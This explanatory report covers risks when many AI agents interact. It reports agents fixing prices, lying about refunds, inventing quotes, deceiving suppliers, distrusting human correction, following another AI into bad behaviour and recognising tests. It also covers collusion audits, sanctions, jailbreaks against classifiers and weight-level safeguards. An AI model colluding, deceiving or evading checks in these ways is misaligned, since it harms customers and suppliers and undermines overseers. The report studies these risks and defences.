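In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them and sets prices, and is scored on its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location, where customers almost always choose the cheapest products. The agents can email one another, trade goods and report unfair behavior.

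In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did the same. All three models also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior. Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind in the new model.

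The cartels became less frequent but didn't go away. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its competitors and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 percent. It often threatened a price war against agents that broke a price agreement. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment by the simulation, whereas older Claude models had more often given ethical reasons.

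Opus 4.8 was also a much worse shopkeeper. Running alone at the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and paid honest ones about twice as much. The effort setting accounts for some of the gap. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787, perhaps because it had less reasoning to store and so summarized its memory less often. Still, Anthropic links the lower profits to a weakness against scammers and in negotiation. The same training seems to have produced both resistance to exploitation and willingness to exploit others, and a developer would want only the resistance.

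Later models followed no steady trend:

- Fable 5, in June, was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten.
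- Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, as told in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted at one point that price-fixing might violate American competition law, then moved toward doing it anyway.
- Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude at all in September, in the four games covered by Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

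The September models also ran the single-agent test six times each, which gives a baseline.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three earned less when they had competitors nearby, as expected if they competed honestly. A successful cartel would have raised their balances at the customers' expense, so the Arena's score rewards collusion. Andon Labs could detect collusion only by examining what the agents wrote and did.

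### The AI Village

The Arena mixes models from different companies, but they all do the same job. The AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest launched in 2025, is much less orderly. It started with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 agents from several developers running eight hours a day. Each has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat. Every one to three weeks they get a new goal, such as raising money for charity or opening online stores.

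In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. It can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't show how often a failure happens or what caused it.

Several of these began with memory. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to write in its memory file, and it summarizes the file when it gets too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose doubts. For example, when the agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, they received a polite, probably automatic rejection from the charity Heifer International. They recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organizations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

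Agents also struggled to tell when a job was finished. In five minutes, while praising each other, they expanded a plan for a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the previous ones. At other times they stopped early because another agent had announced that it was finishing for the day.

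In one game, agents secretly rolled a die each day, and any that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into shared code. A DeepSeek agent decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a secret egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Another time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the public chat and then denied it. It kept denying it even after another agent produced the logs, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

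Human correction didn't always help. Agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents thought those people were trying to deceive them, and a history of the Village later praised the agents for trusting their shared experience. This could be serious when agents have different owners, because each agent might give more weight to a group of other people's agents than to its own owner.

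### Beliefs and habits that spread

More controlled studies have reproduced parts of this pattern. Kozobarich describes a study of the "Mandela effect", in which many people share the same false memory. Researchers exposed agents to discussions where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The exposed agents later repeated the false claims as things they remembered.

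In another study, *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but for a bad reason. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker could have faked, and each then treated the other's agreement as extra confirmation. A test that recorded only their decision would have missed this flaw.

*TerraLingua* tested what makes knowledge last. Its agents lived in a simulated world and could leave written material for later agents. The material helped only when later agents read it, changed it and combined it with other material. When the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative, the agents wrote more at first, but their society became less stable because they spent less effort gathering resources.

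Bad habits, like false beliefs, can spread between agents. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports a 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents worked through ten tasks in a row. The agents usually made a habit of approving each other's work without the required evidence.

It is unclear how easily such things spread in general. Anderson points to a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents was currently easy to limit. He cautions that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas as contagious as those that would arise naturally. The same year, Weckbecker and colleagues studied how agents influence one another through associations hidden in ordinary text, which filters would have much more trouble catching. Anderson also cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organizations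 of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

### Why the results may mislead

Most of Anthropic's groups contained copies of one model, and copies behave alike. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment. This similarity could make a group look worse than a mixed one, because copies rush for the same resource together, or better, because they may find it easier to guess what the others want and agree on a truce. The Mythos 5 truces might be less common if one of the three agents came from another developer.

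Short runs are another weakness, because trust, reputation and bad habits take time to develop. A slide from AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for software developers, lists Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena at 2,000 turns each and every other benchmark at 175 or fewer. Even the codebase test, which ran for four hours, might have had different results after eight, since some of the unsettled fights could have ended in a truce or a lockout.

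Instructions and settings can affect results as much as the choice of model. Changing the effort setting more than doubled Opus 4.8's profit. In the game-building experiment, however, Anthropic tried three prompts, including one that appointed a chief executive, and found little difference. Testers can't tell in advance which results will change easily, so they have to repeat the experiment with different wording. The Arena's single goal of making money may also encourage misconduct that a real owner's fuller instructions would discourage.

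The stakes are also unrealistic, since no real customer loses a refund. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids this by having AI systems think up businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Many have made only a few sales and lost money. The drawback of this approach is that a dishonest agent can cheat real people.

The hardest problem is probably that models can suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic published the results. In one test, 26 percent of the time, the model said without prompting that it might be in an evaluation. In another, which began with the model apparently partway through an act of sabotage, it did so 1 percent of the time. But when the institute asked it to, the model could reliably tell these tests from records of real use, so a model that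 voices no suspicion may still be able to recognize a test.

Agents that suspect they are in a simulation can behave better or worse as a result. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because the simulation might punish it, and sometimes excused it because no real person would suffer. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. Test results may therefore make agents look either safer or less safe than they really are. An agent that shares its suspicion with a group could also change how all the others behave.

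Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test has a limited effect on a model's behavior. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being in a test, the model's behavior changed only modestly. Anthropic also found that the model had more trouble recognizing tests that continued real coding sessions than wholly simulated ones. Designers of group tests could likewise start from records of real projects that involved several agents.

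### Tests before release

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. In August 2026 Anderson found that the cards contained hardly any tests of groups. He named only the Arena and some basic measurements of group ability in the card for Opus 5.

The card for Opus 4.8 had similar measurements. Five agents working together on hard web searches answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for one agent, and took a fifth of the time. On a programming benchmark, a team of three reached a given score about 1.8 times faster than a single agent. These figures are useful to customers, but all the agents in a team were copies working for one principal on one task, so they had no conflicting interests and little reason to deceive or sabotage one another.

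Single-agent safety tests include some influence from other AI systems. The Opus 4.8 card reports how willingly the model goes along with a message, supposedly from another AI system, asking for help in undermining safety measures. Outside testers briefly searched another set of Opus 4.8 conversations for attempts to compromise AI safety and found one clearly serious case, in which the model had followed another AI system's instructions to join in bad behavior. This is a good reason to test models with misbehaving agents as well as misbehaving human users.

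A release test for multi-principal settings would need agents with different owners, different instructions and some reason to compete. It would run the new model alongside competing developers' models as well as copies of itself, and include a few scripted agents that are stubborn, dishonest or too trusting. Each agent should be able to ask its principal what to do, since an agent that can't ask has to choose between disobeying its principal and fighting the other agents. Testers would record how well each principal did, whether outsiders suffered, and any sabotage, even if the agents later made peace.

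Such a test could easily take too long. Ten models can form 715 different groups of four if a group may include copies of the same model. Running each group 120 times for four hours would take 343,200 hours, or 39 years one run at a time. Melting Pot's method needs far fewer runs. Testers could agree on twenty standard groups, each with one empty place, and put every new model into that place. At 120 runs per group, each model would need 2,400 runs, and developers could compare their results.

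One benchmark wouldn't be enough, though. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the four rankings scored 0.10, below the 0.25 that random rankings would average. None of the four benchmarks was chosen to cover multi-agent risks, so nobody yet knows whether population tests would agree any better. A model that comes first in the Arena may still be a poor choice for a shared codebase.

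Developers can buy access to their rivals' public models but not to unreleased ones, so two new models might first interact only after both are released. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from more than one developer before release, could test them together earlier if the developers allowed it.

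## Collusion between agents and how to limit it

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena fixed prices, though they had been told only to make money. An agent can collude while serving its owner faithfully, because the people harmed are customers, who gave it no instructions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for this process, in which agents that seem aligned alone settle into collusion by interacting with one another.

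### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose *n* shops sell the same product at the same cost, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the shops charge what a monopolist would, they share a total profit of π per round, or π/n each. A shop that undercuts the others by a penny takes nearly all of π that round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost forever.

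The discount factor δ is how much a dollar in the next round is worth to a shop now. Continuing to collude is worth

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)),

while undercutting is worth π. Collusion can therefore last if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. It rises because each seller in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

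Even the threshold for eight sellers is easy to meet when prices change often. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a shop that sets prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997, which meets the threshold for more than 3,000 sellers. Impatience is therefore unlikely to be the reason prices stay low in a crowded market. Collusion also requires the sellers to settle on a price and notice when someone cheats, and meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee either.

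Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out how the threshold changes for two sellers when cheating might escape notice. If the others detect it with probability ρ, the same reasoning gives a threshold for *n* equal shops of

δ ≥ (n − 1) / (n − 1 + ρ).

For three shops, the threshold for sustaining collusion is 0.67 if they always notice cheating and 0.95 if they notice it only one time in ten. Software that checks every rival's price every minute brings the chance of noticing cheating close to 1, which makes collusion easier.

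### What pricing agents do

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent received both agents' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would have charged 1.92.

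The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts, and the profitability prompt brought profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, which is 71 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

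The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it choose its price again. The warning raised the price by an average of 0.039, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, but they show that the agents' written reasoning influenced their prices.

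Less patient agents should find it harder to collude, yet telling the agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit made almost no difference. The average price was 1.685 with this prompt, compared with 1.689 with the undercutting prompt it was based on. When Keppo and colleagues told agents running on a DeepSeek model to care only about the current round, prices fell to the competitive level. The two results are compatible, since someone can prefer earlier profit and still care a great deal about later profit.

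In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar game with three to eight agents that all had the same wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they watched a public list and matched one another's prices to the penny. This matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors, because shops selling identical goods would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. The matching amounts to collusion only if the price stays well above cost.

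Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, using agents that couldn't talk to one another and had a discount factor of 0.95. In the simple model above, that discount factor would be high enough for 20 sellers to collude.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

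Keppo and colleagues reported prices only 3 percent above the competitive level for five sellers, because they compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The table instead uses the competitive price that their demand formula implies for each number of sellers. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, so collusion seems to become harder in larger groups, but customers still paid more than the competitive price.

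Differences between agents reduced collusion, though not reliably. The excess for two sellers fell from 22 to 7 percent when one of them couldn't see its rival's past prices. When the two sellers ran on models of different sizes, the excess was still 21 percent. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. With GPT-5-mini, a newer model, hiding the rival's prices from one seller only reduced the excess from 57 to 42 percent.

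### High prices without a cartel

Agents may also charge too much because they have misjudged demand, not because they are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a 2026 paper, defines collusion by how agents would react to a price cut. An auditor could manually lower one agent's price and see whether the other agent cuts its own price enough to make the first cut unprofitable. If it does, the high price depends on a threat of retaliation. If it doesn't, better market data might be enough to correct the price.

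Past prices are a poor substitute for this test, because sellers that compete hard also respond to one another. Fish and colleagues found that agents followed their rival's price changes more closely with the prompt that led to higher prices. But when Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, the agents with the undercutting prompt followed their rivals most closely, and most of their runs ended at or below the competitive price.

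### Auditing a team

Agents can also collude against their own owner, when some members of a team pursue a goal that the team is not supposed to have. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents that transferred hospital patients, divided up software tasks or scheduled meetings.

They count a group of two or more agents as colluding if its coordinated choices lower the team's score by at least some amount Δ:

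F(normal outcome) − F(outcome with the group's choices) ≥ Δ,

where F is the score on the team's intended goal. In practice, the normal outcome comes from a comparable run without collusion.

Nakamura and colleagues measure who benefits by calculating each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The colluding group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the colluders' average. If two colluders have regrets of 1 and 3 and their two teammates have regrets of 5 and 7, the advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. Separately, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

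The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. Their advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, and the message rating rose by at least a point in two models. The count of 11 is weak evidence of hidden collusion on its own, although Nakamura and colleagues take these results as a sign of it. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximize their own joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

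Some of what the experiment measured may also have been ordinary teamwork. One agent that had not been instructed to collude sent a private message suggesting that the agents divide up tasks to avoid duplication. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate. Giving the pair an additional public channel would be a useful comparison.

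The evidence that messages and actions can differ is stronger. Agents often planned to collude and then made harmless choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would raise false alarms about these agents and miss any that colluded without writing anything suspicious. An agent's role also mattered in the hospital, where groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments.

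Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly. But the audits rely on the auditor already knowing which agents belong to the group. Without that knowledge, an auditor would have to check all 190 pairs in a team of 20, and some would look suspicious by chance.

### Making collusion unprofitable

Pierucci and colleagues propose changing what agents gain from colluding, regardless of the agents' values. Their "governance graph" is a public set of rules that specifies the standings an agent can have, such as active or suspended, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the penalties that follow.

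In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had shown that language-model agents divide up such markets. With two firms and two products, each firm can mostly leave one product to its rival.

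The researchers measured this by how much each firm specialized and by the sum of the squared market shares for each product, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.82 for a 90/10 split and 1 for a monopoly. They compared both measures with their values at the Nash equilibrium and gave each run a collusion rating from 0 to 4.

A simple program watched the market for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit, and as a last resort it suspended the firm for several rounds. Firms could reduce their fines by returning to more competitive behavior. Such penalties deter collusion if

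pS ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding brings in an extra 100 per round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must cost at least 400.

The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs for each: these sanctions, a written ban in the agents' prompts, and no rules. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs that used either the same model or two different ones.

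| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average rating for all six pairings, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one model. But the program still imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, so the agents didn't simply learn to obey. The program also looked for much the same signs that the researchers used to measure success. Agents could learn to keep their market shares equal while both produced too little, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage gaming. Suspension, which the program used 12 times, has a further drawback in a market with two firms because it leaves customers with a monopoly.

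Garra compared three remedies in the pricing game, using a scale on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the profitability prompt and no remedy, prices averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to 0.24, and a charge that grew with past overpricing lowered it to 0.08. The agents didn't know how the charge worked and saw only its effect on their profits. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive price pushed the other sellers' prices below the new market's competitive level. These figures are rough because there were only seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt.

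Garra's charge is also easier to calculate in a simulation than in a real market. The simulated regulator knows every firm's costs and the exact demand formula, so it knows the competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate that price, and might punish a firm for having high costs.

Written instructions are easier to apply, but their effects vary widely. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, barely covering costs. The ban in the Cournot market had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average rating rose from 2.9 to 3.6. A firm that profits from collusion also has little reason to forbid it, and outsiders may be unable to check the prompt.

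### Parallel prices and the law

Competition law targets agreements. Agents that negotiate price floors in a private channel look much like a traditional cartel, and they leave a written record. Tacit collusion, in which agents match a public price without communicating, is harder to prosecute because it is often lawful when people do it.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law can tolerate tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult, unstable and prone to error. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, pairs of patient agents settled on a high price in every run, after about 195 rounds on average. If sellers updated their prices every five minutes, that would take about 16 hours. The paper also considers the objection that executives may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond, so forbidding software to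 do the same could distort competition. This objection is weaker if software succeeds at colluding much more often than people do.

Looking for bad intentions won't do much to limit collusion between pricing agents. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered no. Several honest merchants could each get that answer, use the model to set prices, and still end up overcharging their customers. Regulating prompts would also be difficult, because wording that seems harmless can lead agents to set higher prices.

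Regulators could instead limit what competing agents know about one another, though hiding prices altogether would hurt customers, who need to compare them. Keppo and colleagues see their results on hidden prices as support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing between competitors. They also cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised German gas stations' margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Regulators might therefore focus most on markets where every seller uses a pricing algorithm.

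Limits on collusion can also get in the way of cooperation that people want. An agent that sees how a price war hurts every seller is using much the same skill as the agents that ended their fight over a shared codebase with a truce. Training agents never to match a rival's restraint might prevent cartels, but it could also ruin an agreement to stop overfishing. The difference is in who is harmed, and an agent may not be able to tell. For example, two delivery firms save fuel by sharing a truck, but their agents may learn enough about each other's costs while arranging it to coordinate prices.

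One option is to let agents discuss deliveries in a channel that a monitor reads, and have separate agents with no access to that channel set the prices. That would make it harder for the agents to agree on a price floor, but the pricing agents could still match each other's prices exactly.

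## Safeguards against misuse when many developers hold capable models

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops a person from using a model to cause serious harm, such as training the model to refuse questions about making nerve gas. Each developer builds safeguards for its own models. But misuse, unlike collusion, requires only one model that will help, so people who want to do harm may just switch from a careful developer's models to a careless developer's.

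### The least protected model

Suppose 20 developers each offer a capable model, and each model independently fails to stop a given dangerous request 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent.

That is the chance of success for someone who asks all 20 models. Real models are not equally well protected, so an attacker who knows which one is weakest can do better. Suppose 19 of them still fail 1 percent of the time, but the last one fails half the time. Picking a model at random would succeed about 3.5 percent of the time. Asking the weakest model first would succeed half the time, and trying the other 19 as well would raise the chance to 59 percent.

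The 19 careful developers can do little about this. If they all made their safeguards ten times more reliable, the attacker's chance would fall only from 59 to 51 percent. If the careless developer instead matched the others' current reliability, the attacker's chance would fall to 18 percent.

The argument doesn't depend much on the models' safeguards failing independently. If all 20 models had the same blind spots, an attacker would gain less from trying every one than the first calculation suggests, but the least protected model would be no better protected. Capability matters a great deal, because a model with no safeguards adds little danger if it provides no more information than a library book. The risk depends on the least protected of the models that are capable enough for the job, and as models improve, more of them reach that level.

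Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them (Amodei, 2026). This is true of each system taken alone, but when many developers hold capable models, whether anyone can misuse at least one of them depends on the developer with the worst safeguards.

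### Layers of protection for hosted models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can check every request and change the safeguards at any time, so it can use several safeguards together.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and it stops people who ask openly and give up when refused. More determined people look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works for most of the dangerous questions in a field, so a person who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

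The next layer is classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic described its first set in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). These classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several successors to the older system, which checked requests and answers separately. An "exchange classifier" checks each answer together with its request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To compare the designs, Anthropic had people try to get protected models to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability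 if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight. They considered an answer useful if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as one from a model without safeguards.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

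The exchange classifier's rate was about half the older system's, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally good, the newer one would still look at least this much better about a quarter of the time. Attack times also favor the exchange classifier. Four methods got useful answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work, while only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

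The exchange classifier also cost about 50 percent more to run than the older system, which is why the researchers tried two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10 percent of the traffic to a larger one that costs three times as much. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43.

The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. The final design replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of dangerous content in the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. The finished system used a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In a trial on real traffic,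 it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts on this system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a strong result, but it partly reflects who made the attempts. Experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

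Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent on a test of hard science questions without a jailbreak, 32 percent under one kind of jailbreak and 49 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between the two jailbreaks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that degrade the answers less.

Even an excellent classifier can't identify who is asking. If it flags 0.05 percent of exchanges, that is 500 in every million. If ten of the million were dangerous, at least 490 of the flagged exchanges would be innocent. Many of those would probably come from virologists and security engineers, whose work involves asking questions that sound alarming.

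Account checks and tiered access are meant to limit misuse. In December 2025, Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* described OpenAI's plan to give security professionals tiered access for defensive work. OpenAI's systems also block suspicious requests or pass them to a less capable model. Tiers let a developer be strict by default without cutting off defenders. But whoever sets the tiers decides who gets the strongest tools, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be left out if she has no employer to vouch for her.

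Monitoring covers whole accounts over days or weeks instead of single exchanges. The steps of a long project can each look harmless, as they did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, while the overall pattern reveals the misuse. Staff can then close the account. Monitoring works better against hacking, which takes many steps, than against a request for a dangerous recipe, where one answer may give the user enough before staff can act.

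Someone whose account is closed by one company can still go to another. If companies shared reports of abuse, the second company would know to monitor that person more closely, which would most help developers whose own safeguards are weak. According to Swiss IT Magazine, OpenAI also planned to work with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on common standards for threats and safeguards. Neither measure would affect developers that don't take part, but agreeing on standards is probably easier than exchanging reports about particular people, because a report may reveal a customer's private conversations and may be wrong.

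### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer gives up most of these layers when it publishes a model's weights, because people can then run their own copies with no classifier, account or monitoring. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, notes that refusal training survives the release, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

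Some developers hardly seem to use even that. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese open models. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So in the example of 20 models, the weakest one fails nearly all the time rather than half the time.

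Any safeguard for an open model has to be in the weights. Developers use tamper-resistant training to try to make safeguards that survive further training by someone else. Circuit breaking, a leading method, scrambles the model's handling of a dangerous subject. The developer adjusts the model until its internal activity for text on that subject bears no relation to what it was before, while activity for harmless text stays the same. Latent adversarial training can strengthen the effect. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted behavior, and trains the model to behave well anyway.

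These methods seem to suppress knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cited many studies in which further training undid such safeguards within several hundred steps, or small adjustments to the model. In the paper's own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working as the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard by accident.

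O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning risky biology by filtering its training data. They took key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and stayed in. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, using less than 1 percent as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data.

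The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on public multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with an expected 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

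On the harder version, filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. Training them on encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, and even 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject restored little. They withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the older safeguards.

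Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data. The experiment therefore shows that relearning is slow, but it provides less evidence about what a government or company with far more text and computing power could do. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of the missing facts from what it does know.

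Supplied documents are a more immediate weakness of filtered models. When O'Brien and colleagues gave these models a passage containing the answer, they used it well. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist using the passage, and the two defenses complemented each other in other tests too. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about the subject, but this often raised their scores.

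O'Brien and colleagues suggest that supplying a model with documents may not add much danger, since someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker if a model can turn a hundred papers into a plan that the reader couldn't have made alone.

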